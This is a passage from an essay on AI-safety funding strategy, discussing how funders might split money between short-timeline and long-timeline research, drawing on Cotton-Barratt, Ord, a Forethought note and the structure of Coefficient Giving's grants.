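Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic assumption, splitting money between short and long projects is better than spending it all on one kind. Suppose a funder has $100 million and thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will come too soon for long research to help. Assume for simplicity that only short projects help in that case, only long ones help otherwise, and success is equally valuable in both. The funder should then spend $60 million on short projects and $40 million on long ones. The best split also depends on what other funders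 support. If they already spend $50 million on short projects and nothing on long ones, the funder should instead spend $40 million on short projects and $60 million on long ones.

People disagree about whether the field now favours short or long timelines. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt worried that too few people were preparing for powerful AI to come soon. Ord now thinks governments and most academics still make that mistake, but that people who specialise in AI risk may be neglecting work that takes five years or more. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he agreed that work for short timelines has special advantages, since it is more concrete and covers the period when society is least prepared, but he rejected the idea that everyone should choose projects that produce results quickly.

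Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that the answer differs for researchers and donors. Experienced researchers who can start immediately may do the most good by preparing for AI research to become fully automated by 2027, because few others can help in time. Donors may do more good by preparing for this to happen in 2035, since new organisations need years to hire and train people before they can use large sums well. Forethought, a research nonprofit, calls this a rough note and isn't confident in its methods, but the reasoning about money is persuasive, because a donor who gives $1 billion in December 2026 can't add a thousand experienced alignment researchers to the field by March.

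Coefficient Giving's hedge across different subjects and dates may be weaker than it looks, because it relies mostly on short grants. A team studying a question that would matter in 2036 still has to plan around a renewal in 2029. To hedge against AI coming late, a funder also has to promise some of the later years' money now and say what would make it stop paying, which could include a change in AI timelines. If powerful AI looked two years away in 2029, the researchers could spend the remaining money turning their existing work into something developers could use.
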